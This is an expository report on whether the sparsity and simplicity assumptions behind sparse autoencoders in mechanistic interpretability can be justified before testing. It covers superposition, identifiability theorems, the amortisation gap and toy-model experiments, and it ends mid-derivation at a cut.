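# Can sparsity and simplicity priors in interpretability be justified before they are tested?

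## What does it mean to assume that features are sparse and simple?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through the quantities it computes internally. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that researchers often study, the main activation vector at each layer has 512 entries, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

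Researchers want to rewrite these vectors in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The best-known methods assume that features are simple and that they are sparse, which roughly means that only a few are present at once. Both words have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

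### Neurons, directions and superposition

Activation vectors can rarely be interpreted one entry, or neuron, at a time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

A neuron can come to respond to more than one feature in two ways. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the milder one with two features stored along two perpendicular directions. If each direction lies along one neuron, each neuron has one meaning. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the network loses no information, and rotating them back gives each neuron one meaning again. The other way is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the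 vector has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap.

Both explanations treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which in symbols reads

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where x is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength with which that feature is present. Shi and colleagues' definition stops there. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, build more into theirs: the directions must far outnumber the dimensions, they must be nearly perpendicular to one another, and only a small number of the strengths may differ from zero on any input. With sparsity inside the definition, evidence that features are directions can pass for evidence that they are sparse. But a network could perfectly well add up feature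 directions and have most of them present all the time. It is safer to keep the name for the sum alone.

Sparsity matters to superposition because overlapping features interfere only when they occur together. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, in which a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second makes a mistake only when both are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

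### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one to find such directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) were among the first to apply SAEs to language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They explicitly assumed that every activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown directions, and trained an SAE to look for those directions. An SAE usually works as follows.

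1. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative results with zero. The output z is a list of numbers called latents, usually many more of them than x has entries.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent by a direction of its own and adds up the results (plus a constant vector) to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. The full set of directions is the dictionary.
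3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following loss small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ, a number the researcher chooses, times the L1 norm of the latents (the sum of their absolute values). Cunningham and colleagues also fixed every dictionary direction at the same length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

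*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the weighted sum in a sparse autoencoder's decoder to the linear representation hypothesis, and the choice of more latents than dimensions to superposition. The penalty introduces the sparsity assumption.

To see what the penalty does, suppose there is only one latent, its direction has length one, and x has a component of size a along it. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, where z cannot be negative. Its minimum is at z = a − λ/2 when a is larger than λ/2, and at exactly zero otherwise. The penalty therefore removes weak components and shrinks strong ones by λ/2. The zeros are exact because the absolute value has a corner at zero, as *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) explains for the same penalty in models of biological neurons. The penalty's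 slope stays at λ as z decreases to zero, whereas the slope of a squared penalty shrinks to zero.

Later designs impose sparsity more directly. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the TopK SAE, in which the encoder keeps the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Researchers compare all these designs by L0, the number of latents active on an input, usually reported as an average.

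Many papers, including Peng and colleagues', call the latents themselves "features". In this report, a latent is only a candidate for a feature, because much of the dispute is about whether latents correspond to features.

### The L1 penalty as a statement about probability

The penalty in the SAE loss can also be read as a prior, an assumption about the answer made before looking at the data. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains this interpretation for language models, building on older work on sparse coding, and Mencattini and colleagues give the full proof.

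Take the dictionary as already fixed. Suppose that each activation vector is a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Suppose also that, before seeing the vector, a researcher gives each latent a probability density proportional to exp(−β|z|). This is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails (or one such tail, if latents cannot be negative). Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data by the prior, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

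−log p(z | x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + β‖z‖₁ + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²β. The code that minimises the loss is therefore the most probable code under these assumptions, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate. A large λ can reflect a belief that latents are mostly near zero or that the data are noisy, and the loss is the same either way.

The proof describes a real SAE only approximately. It takes the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary during training. An SAE's encoder also produces a code in one pass instead of solving for the most probable one, so its code can be less probable than the best available. Mencattini and colleagues call this shortfall the amortization gap. The prior also includes an assumption beyond sparsity. Lubana and colleagues show that summing the penalty over tokens amounts to assuming that the latents at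 different tokens are independent, which is implausible for running text.

The Laplace distribution is also a poor description of sparse features. It is continuous, so a draw from it has zero probability of being exactly zero. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) makes this point against reading the L1 penalty as a sparse prior. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) proved in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* that, in large problems, a list of independent Laplace draws is not even close to sparse, because keeping only its few largest entries gives a bad approximation of the whole. A prior under which features are often truly absent must give positive probability to exactly zero, as the "spike and slab" priors of Bayesian statistics do. With a Laplace prior, the most probable code contains zeros because it is the peak of the posterior distribution,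 and for those features the peak lies at the prior's sharp corner at zero.

Someone can train with an L1 penalty without believing that features are Laplace-distributed. A Laplace prior leads to the L1 penalty, but Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) argue in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* that the reverse inference is mistaken, since people mostly choose the penalty because it produces zeros. They cite a case in which the task is to recover an unknown list of numbers from a small set of measurements with little noise. When the numbers are drawn from a Laplace distribution, the L1 method does worse than ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty and produces no zeros. The L1 method does well when the numbers come from a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few very large values among many small ones. It can therefore give a poor estimate even when its prior is true, and a good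 one when its prior is false. These results are for known directions, and an SAE has the harder task of learning them, but they show that a penalty can work well without the corresponding prior being true.

TopK makes an equally strong assumption about sparsity, but the assumption is easier to see because it doesn't have to be interpreted in terms of probability. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) points out that K is a hard limit that the researcher sets and training never adjusts.

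### Several kinds of sparse, several kinds of simple

"Sparse" most often means that few latents or features are active on any one input. It can also mean that each one is rarely active across inputs. The average number of latents active per input (the average L0) equals the sum of the latents' activation frequencies, but neither kind of sparsity guarantees the other. If a dictionary has 100,000 latents, each active on 1% of tokens, an average of 1,000 are active at once, nearly twice the number of entries in a Pythia-70M activation vector. A TopK SAE with K = 32 has at most 32 latents active on each token, but the same latent can be active on every token.

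A third use of "sparse" concerns connections. Zhao defines a circuit as a small directed graph of internal variables that suffices to reproduce some behaviour under specified interventions. Researchers who look for circuits hope that few components matter to a given behaviour and that few links join them. Sparse activity does not guarantee this, because three features might be active on a token and each might influence thousands of others in the next layer.

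"Simple" is even more ambiguous. It may mean having few entities, such as a small dictionary, which trades off against sparsity. A dictionary with one latent for every distinct activation vector in the data would reach an L0 of one, but it would be as long as the dataset. Description length, the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary and the codes, is meant to account for both dictionary size and sparsity. Simple may instead mean linear, as in the sum of directions above, though the example of two features in one number shows that a network can store features linearly even when only a nonlinear decoder can recover them well. Or it may mean easy for a person to read, which depends on people as much as on networks. Zhao distinguishes this legibility from faithfulness to the network's computation, and notes that a large, automatically extracted graph may be faithful but unreadable.

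### Three claims that need separate support

When a researcher calls sparsity a reasonable assumption, the remark can be a claim about the network, about method, or about the reader.

As a claim about the network, sparsity means that only a few of its features are present on a typical input. This is true or false regardless of whether anyone trains an SAE, but the answer depends on what counts as having a feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The first is that a property is statistically present in the activation vector. Higher levels include identifying the property's direction, showing that intervening on it changes behaviour, and predicting the network's behaviour in cases not used to build the explanation. A network could carry many readable properties at each token but use only a few of them, which would make it dense at the first level and sparse at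 the level that requires an effect on behaviour.

The claim about method is that a procedure that favours sparse codes recovers features better than one that does not. Whether this is true depends on the task and on which procedures are compared. Many dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, so some further preference is needed to choose among them, but this does not determine what that preference should be. Gribonval and Nikolova's case shows that the claim about method can differ greatly from any belief about how the unknown quantities are distributed.

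The claim about the reader is that people find sparse answers easier to understand and use. A person can inspect twenty active latents but not ten thousand. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent from text that activated it, then measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. SAE latents scored well above individual neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage declined through the network and was minimal in the final layer. This is decent evidence for the claim about the reader in the earlier layers of a small model. It doesn't support the claim about the network, because a description can predict when a latent is active even if the network doesn't use the corresponding direction.

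The usual mistake is to argue for one of these claims and then rely on another. For example, someone might treat readable latents as proof that the network is sparse, or think short answers are correct because they are convenient.

### What "before testing" means

To justify an assumption before testing it is to give a reason for it that does not depend on checking it against the network under study. This is a weaker requirement than "a priori" justification in philosophy, which excludes experience altogether. A researcher about to train an SAE on a new language model may appeal to mathematics, toy models, the statistics of text, sparse coding in neuroscience, or results on other language models, but not to evidence from the new model itself.

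The same measurement can therefore test an assumption about one model and be only indirect evidence about another. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activation vectors of two language models occupy, and found that the number rises steadily with a token's position in the text. For those two models, this result counts against any method that assumes the same sparsity at every position. How much it counts for a third model depends on how similar the models are.

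If a researcher tunes K by trying several values and keeping the one that best reconstructs this network's activations, the choice already depends on evidence from the network. That value then has no justification before testing, even if the general expectation of sparsity does.

The restriction also affects the three claims differently. The claim about the network is empirical, and outside evidence can at most make it probable. Parts of the claim about method can be proved, given a model of how the data arise, but whether the network fits that model is also an empirical question. The claim about the reader depends mostly on what people can follow, which researchers can study without examining the new network.

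## Why does finding features need a prior at all?

The claim about method rests partly on the fact that many dictionaries reconstruct the same activation vectors equally well. Without a prior, finding features is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow more than one answer. Researchers can make this argument before looking at any network, and it is hard to dispute, but they can easily overestimate how much it shows.

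### Two dictionaries for the same points

Suppose a network's activation vectors have two entries, and the network produces the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). With one dictionary direction along each axis, every point needs one active direction. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, its directions become (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and every point needs both. The point (1, 0), for instance, is the sum of about 0.71 times each direction.

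Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error on all three points, so that measure can't distinguish them. A sparsity prior favors the standard dictionary, which uses three nonzero coefficients with a total L1 norm of 4, over the rotated one, which uses six with a total of about 5.66. A squared penalty would not separate them, because rotation leaves the sum of the squared coefficients unchanged.

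For the points (1, 1) and (2, −2), the rotated dictionary is sparser instead, because each point needs one direction in it and two in the standard dictionary. The data determine which dictionary is sparser, but the researcher's prior is the only reason to treat the sparser one as correct.

If the network produces all five points, which dictionary is sparser depends on how sparsity is measured. The standard dictionary uses seven nonzero coefficients and the rotated one uses eight, so the standard one is sparser by count. But the L1 norms add up to 10 for the standard dictionary and about 9.90 for the rotated one, so the L1 penalty favours the rotated dictionary. A dictionary with all four directions would need only one nonzero coefficient per point, but it would be twice as large.

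The same freedom exists in any number of dimensions. If a dictionary D with codes z reconstructs the data, so does DM⁻¹ with codes Mz, for any invertible matrix M. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that a linear autoencoder with no more latents than dimensions has this problem. It finds the right subspace but does not determine the directions within it.

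With more latents than dimensions, most vectors have infinitely many exact codes even when the dictionary is fixed. An SAE without a sparsity penalty could reach zero reconstruction error by giving each neuron two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, but we would learn nothing about features from those latents.

### The impossibility theorems

More data does not remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the classical case, in which the data are linear mixtures of independent Gaussian factors. Two such factors with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data reveals the original axes. If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the axes.

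ICA's guarantee depends on the mixing being linear. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that for data without temporal structure, there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. For any two measured variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first, so the first variable could itself be mistaken for a hidden component. They also showed that in two dimensions, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (it preserves angles) and some further assumptions hold.

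*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related theorem about methods that try to give each factor behind the data its own entry in a representation. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a probability density, that the function turning factors into observations is unrestricted, and that the method uses only the observations. For any such set of factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. Stretching each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotating the result, and undoing the stretching produces one such set. Adjusting the function to match the new factors leaves the distribution of observations unchanged, so no method can distinguish the two sets.

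The theorem matters for SAEs because independent Laplace-distributed features satisfy its assumptions. As stated, it does not cover spike and slab priors, which have no density. If features could combine through an arbitrary nonlinear function, the Laplace prior behind the L1 penalty would not identify them. An SAE avoids this problem because its decoder is linear, which rules out most of the alternatives. The uniqueness that people attribute to sparsity therefore depends just as much on the linear representation hypothesis.

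Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, try to derive linearity instead of assuming it. They argue that a network trained for classification represents the factors behind its data linearly if the map from factors to activation vectors is invertible and the task depends on all the factors. Sparse coding can then separate the factors. But they also expect far more factors than dimensions, and a linear map into fewer dimensions can be invertible only on a restricted set of factor combinations, such as sparse ones. Their argument for linearity therefore depends on sparsity or a similar restriction.

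Locatello and colleagues conclude that finding the true factors requires assumptions about both the method and the data. They do not conclude that it is hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. An assumption built into the method makes it settle on particular solutions, but those solutions are the true factors only if the data have the matching structure.

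The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods that encourage independent factors. The methods mostly achieved the statistical property that their losses rewarded. Yet the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. Similarly, an SAE with a low L0 has achieved the sparsity that its training rewarded, but this doesn't show that its latents are the network's features.

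### When a sparse answer is unique

Some theorems guarantee a unique answer if the data really are sparse. The simplest concerns codes for a known dictionary. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k active entries. If a vector had two, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

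The dictionary that contains both axes and both diagonals has a spark of three, because no two of its directions are parallel and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Codes with one active direction are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, since (3, 1) is a sum of multiples of the two axis directions and also of the two diagonals. The spark of any dictionary is at most one more than the number of dimensions, so the uniqueness condition fails whenever the number of active latents is more than half the number of dimensions.

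The spark condition requires every activation vector to be an exact sum of at most k known directions. It is also impractical to check, because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note. Researchers often use the mutual coherence μ instead, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. This condition is easy to check but far too strict for ordinary SAEs. With 40 active latents, μ would have to be below 0.013, but by the Welch bound, any set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has at least one pair with an absolute cosine of about 0.033 or more.

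The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below one and every sufficiently sparse z. In words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length, which means that the directions in any small group are nearly perpendicular to one another. If this holds for all codes with up to 2k active entries, two different codes with k active entries cannot give the same vector. Codes that differ a lot also give vectors that differ a lot, so a little noise does little harm. Random dictionaries usually have the property once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions. A network's feature directions are the product of training, though, and nothing guarantees that they behave like random ones.

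An SAE also has to learn its dictionary, which is harder. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is still enough, given enough suitably varied examples. If the data are exact sums of at most k directions from a dictionary whose spark exceeds 2k, then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most k active entries must be the original one, up to the order and scaling of its directions. This holds whichever algorithm finds the dictionary, as long as the reconstruction is exact.

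The theorem requires every possible set of k features to occur together, often enough and with strengths that vary independently. If two features always occur together, the data may determine the plane they span but not the two directions within it, which is the rotation problem again. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random examples of each possible set are enough. That is easy to satisfy when only one feature is active at a time. With 4,096 features and two active at a time, it takes about 25 million examples. With 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets, and no dataset could contain them all. These numbers are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say they leave room for improvement.

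*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy measurements. Every version still depends mainly on the assumption that the data came from a sparse combination of directions. If they did not, an SAE will still return a dictionary, but the theorem does not apply.

### Other assumptions that fix an answer

The need for a prior is not evidence for sparsity in particular, because several other assumptions also make the answer unique.

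Independence is the oldest alternative to sparsity. Two independent factors, each spread evenly between 1 and 2, are not sparse, because neither is ever zero. Their values fill a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle of its range. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, so a method that looks for independent factors can find the original axes. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the proof of identifiability for linear independent component analysis (ICA) as a great advance on classical factor analysis, which could not distinguish the original axes from rotated ones.

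Ordering can also resolve them. Wang and colleagues describe a training loss that cuts the code off after a random number of entries, so the earliest entries have to carry the most information. If the directions are perpendicular and there are no more latents than dimensions, this loss recovers the principal components in order, starting with the direction that accounts for the most variation. On the five points above, principal component analysis (without subtracting the mean) selects a dictionary rotated about 28 degrees clockwise, in which every point needs both directions. Counting coefficients, adding up their absolute values, and ranking directions by variation therefore select three different dictionaries for the same data, all of which reconstruct the points exactly.

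Temporal structure can identify factors even when the mixing is nonlinear. *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of his papers, describes two such methods from 2016 and 2017. Later work uses an extra observed variable, such as a class label, and assumes that the factors are independent once its value is known. Labeling the factors themselves is more direct still. Researchers can use these options with language models, since text comes in order and some of its properties can be labeled.

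Sparsity has one advantage over several of these alternatives. Sparse dictionary learning can find more directions than there are dimensions, while standard ICA and principal component analysis cannot. If a network stores features in superposition, sparsity can therefore identify features that those methods miss. But this is a reason to prefer sparsity only if we already have reason to expect superposition, and the argument from non-uniqueness does not provide one.

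### Whether sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

Even if activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions, an ordinary SAE can miss the unique answer because of the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by computing the code in one pass. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder consisting of a matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions, even where a slower method could recover them all.

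Their proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose two features are active together. For a latent to equal the first feature's strength exactly, whatever the strength of the second, the encoder's reading for that latent must not pick up the second feature. If any two features can occur together, each latent needs a reading direction perpendicular to every feature direction except its own. There can be at most as many such reading directions as dimensions, and superposition means there are more features than dimensions.

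The theorem requires exact recovery of every possible code, but an encoder that fails on some codes may do well on most of those that occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features under certain conditions. The algorithm adjusts each latent's added constant to control how often the latent is active. The proof assumes that the data come from a statistical model with sparse, non-negative codes, so it shows what an SAE can do if sparsity holds but gives no reason to think that it does.

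O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on synthetic data, which they generated from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, and its codes had a correlation with the true ones more than 10% higher than the SAE's. On activations from GPT-2 Small, an encoder with an extra hidden layer produced latents that were easier to describe. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when these latents were active with a median F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 1) of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE. Sparse coding's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to GPT-2 Small, where it scored no better than the SAE. The researchers attributed this to poor training.

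*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a more modest standard that doesn't require knowing the true features. It calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. If the runs disagree, at least one of them has missed the true features, though they could also agree and all be wrong.

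They show that a stable dictionary is not enough. Their counterexample contains two different pairs of directions in the same plane, much like the axes and diagonals above. Two encoders can use the same dictionary with the same reconstruction error and still activate different latents. They then prove that the dictionary and the codes are both nearly unique under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low on essentially all inputs.
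- The restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that actually occur.
- Latents appear in varied enough company that no two always occur together.
- The strengths of the latents that are active together vary in enough different ways.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with a proof assistant and found that the last condition, as first stated, was too weak. They strengthened it to repair the theorem.

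To see how stable SAEs are in practice, they trained several with different random seeds, each with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. One dataset was synthetic and consisted of noiseless sums of random directions in 768 dimensions. Another consisted of activation vectors from the language model Pythia-160M. The table gives the average cosine between matched dictionary directions in two runs, and the overlap (the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

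| SAE design (Nelson and colleagues) | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative latents allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with a penalty for overlapping directions | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

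The ordinary TopK SAE did badly on the synthetic data even though the data were exactly sparse, partly because the synthetic strengths could be negative and TopK latents cannot. With latents that could be negative and a better encoder, separate runs agreed almost perfectly. The uniqueness theorems give us reason to hope for such agreement when the data are sparse and the method can find the answer.

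On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but its runs agreed with each other the least. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the difficulty, and add that the SAEs may be too small to represent the activations well. The activation vectors may also not be sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case the theorems give no reason to expect a single answer. Even the best design left a squared error of 0.148 on vectors of length one, while Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes an error of zero.

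## Is there reason to expect sparse features before looking at the network?

The uniqueness theorems assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions, so they are not evidence that this is true. Researchers who expect sparsity before examining a network usually argue from what the training data contain, how much a layer can store, or how brains seem to work.

### Rare concepts in the data

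*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues from the data that features should be sparse. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and most tokens in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. If a language model has features for such things, only a few should be present at any one token.

Specific concepts are almost certainly rare, but many rare features can be active at once if there are enough of them. Suppose a model has a million features, ranked from most to least common, and the feature at rank i is present on a fraction 1/i of tokens. The average number active at once is the sum of these fractions, about 14. If the fraction is 1/√i instead, the average is about 2,000. Most features are rare in both cases. The feature in the middle of the ranking is present on one token in 500,000 in the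 first case and about one in 700 in the second.

The number of features active at once therefore depends on how quickly their frequency falls with rank. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which token frequencies fall roughly as 1/i. This is encouraging but provides little evidence about concepts, because each position holds exactly one token, whereas a tense, a topic, a tone and a language can all apply at the same position. Researchers would need a list of a model's concepts to measure how often they occur, and they train SAEs because they don't have one.

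### Sparse causes, dense variables

The argument's weakest step is inferring sparsity in the network from sparsity in the world. Things in the world may be sparse without being the variables that the network computes with.

Critics of SAEs have illustrated this with an imaginary network that draws whatever animal a user requests. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers alone. Each animal is rarely requested, but every drawing depends on all fifty numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find a "giraffe" latent and an "elephant" latent, since each request involves only one animal. Yet the later layers do not use a giraffe variable. If someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, those layers would draw a unicorn, even if unicorns had never appeared in training.

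We have a general reason to expect variables like these fifty. Features that exclude one another are partly redundant, because if we know that "giraffe" is present, we also know that "elephant" is absent. A network with limited space can replace thousands of such features with a few numbers that combine freely. If networks do this, they use dense variables to describe a sparse world.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model can do many different tasks but does only a few at a time. Variables for tail length are inactive when the text is a Latin exercise or a computer program. Suppose a model has 20,000 separate tasks, each with its own fifty variables, and performs one task at each token. It then has a million features but uses only fifty at each token, so its features are sparse overall even though all the features for the current task are active.

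This reply supports expecting sparse features if the tasks are that numerous and use separate variables, but both are guesses about the network. Even then, the uniqueness theorems that SAEs rely on do not cover fifty variables that are always active together. Sparsity would help researchers separate the tasks but not identify which variables each task uses.

### Toy models of superposition

The capacity argument is that a language model has far more useful features to store than it has dimensions, so it can store them only if few are active at once.

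Much of the support for the middle step comes from the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. Each input was a list of features, x. Every feature was zero with a fixed probability, which they called the sparsity, and was otherwise drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuilt it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

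With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

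Suppose only feature i is active. The network's reading for another feature j is the overlap between their two directions, multiplied by the strength of i, plus the constant bⱼ. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU turns the reading into zero, which is correct. If the overlap is slightly positive, a negative constant can cancel it. So with the ReLU, overlap causes little error when features occur alone, but when several are active, their unwanted contributions can add up to more than the constant can cancel.

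*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a similar result for a nearly identical network. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, gives all features equal importance and lets their values be negative. The paper bounds how far the best possible weights reduce the error below that of a network that always outputs zero. If the stored features do not overlap, the reduction is of order pd, where p is the probability that a feature is present and d is the number of dimensions. If they do overlap, the reduction is of order pd³ when the network uses the cube and features are very sparse. Ignoring constants, overlap in ten dimensions therefore makes the reduction 100 times larger once each feature is present on fewer than one input in a thousand. When features are nearly always present, overlap increases the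 reduction by at most a constant factor, under a further assumption about how feature values are distributed. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not match.

These results show that sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. The capacity argument depends on the reverse inference, from superposition to sparsity, which is less secure.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the ReLU experiments with 20 dimensions and three random seeds per setting. The first run seemed to show superposition even with only 20 features. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of them overlapped, although there was room to keep them all apart. Longer training removed the overlap. Very sparse features appear in few training batches, so the network takes longer to separate them. Overlapping directions can therefore mean that training is unfinished.

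With 40 features, genuine superposition appeared even at low sparsity. About 74% of the features overlapped with others when each was absent only 30% of the time. At that level, an average of 28 features were active at once, which is more than the number of dimensions. Training still favored storing features with overlap, despite the errors this caused. Researchers who found superposition in a language model therefore could not conclude from that alone that few features are active at once, let alone few enough for anyone to recover them.

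Sharing dimensions can also help when features are never absent. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of the toy model with a quadratic objective, in which sharing can help when a feature's kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails of its distribution are) is above 3, the Gaussian value. A feature that is usually zero can easily pass this threshold, but so does a Laplace-distributed feature, which has a kurtosis of 6 and is never exactly zero.

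Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. They also assumed that there are more features than dimensions, which is the first premise of the capacity argument.

### How many features fit?

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long sparse list from a few measurements, gives a rough estimate of how many dimensions are needed. If at most K of M features are active, random dictionaries need a number of dimensions proportional to K ln(M/K) to have the restricted isometry property. That many dimensions is also enough to recover every feature's strength exactly, by finding the code with the smallest L1 norm that reproduces the vector.

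Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and the model has a million features. If 50 are active at once, K ln(M/K) is about 495, well within the limit. If 500 are active, it is about 3,800, close to the limit. It reaches 4,096 at about 545 active features, or 0.05% of the total.

The calculation ignores the constant of proportionality. With 50 active features, the features would still fit if the constant were as large as eight, but with 500 they would not fit even if it were 1.1. The figure of a million features is an illustration, and the calculation doesn't show that a model has that many.

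Finding the code with the smallest L1 norm means solving an optimisation problem for every activation vector, but the next layer of a network does not do this. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish the claim that the network stores features linearly, as a sum of directions, from the claim that it can also read them linearly, with one weighted sum per feature. Researchers often conflate the two.

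Linear reading is much more demanding, because each active feature can disturb the reading of every other one. If feature j has storage direction aⱼ and strength zⱼ, and bᵢ is the list of weights used to read feature i, the reading is

bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over the other active features

Suppose the strengths lie between −1 and 1, and each unwanted product bᵢ · aⱼ is at most μ in size. With K features active, the total disturbance can reach about Kμ. To keep it below a tolerance ε, μ must be about ε/K. Fitting M directions with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to ln(M)/μ², or K² ln(M)/ε², which now grows with the square of the number of active features.

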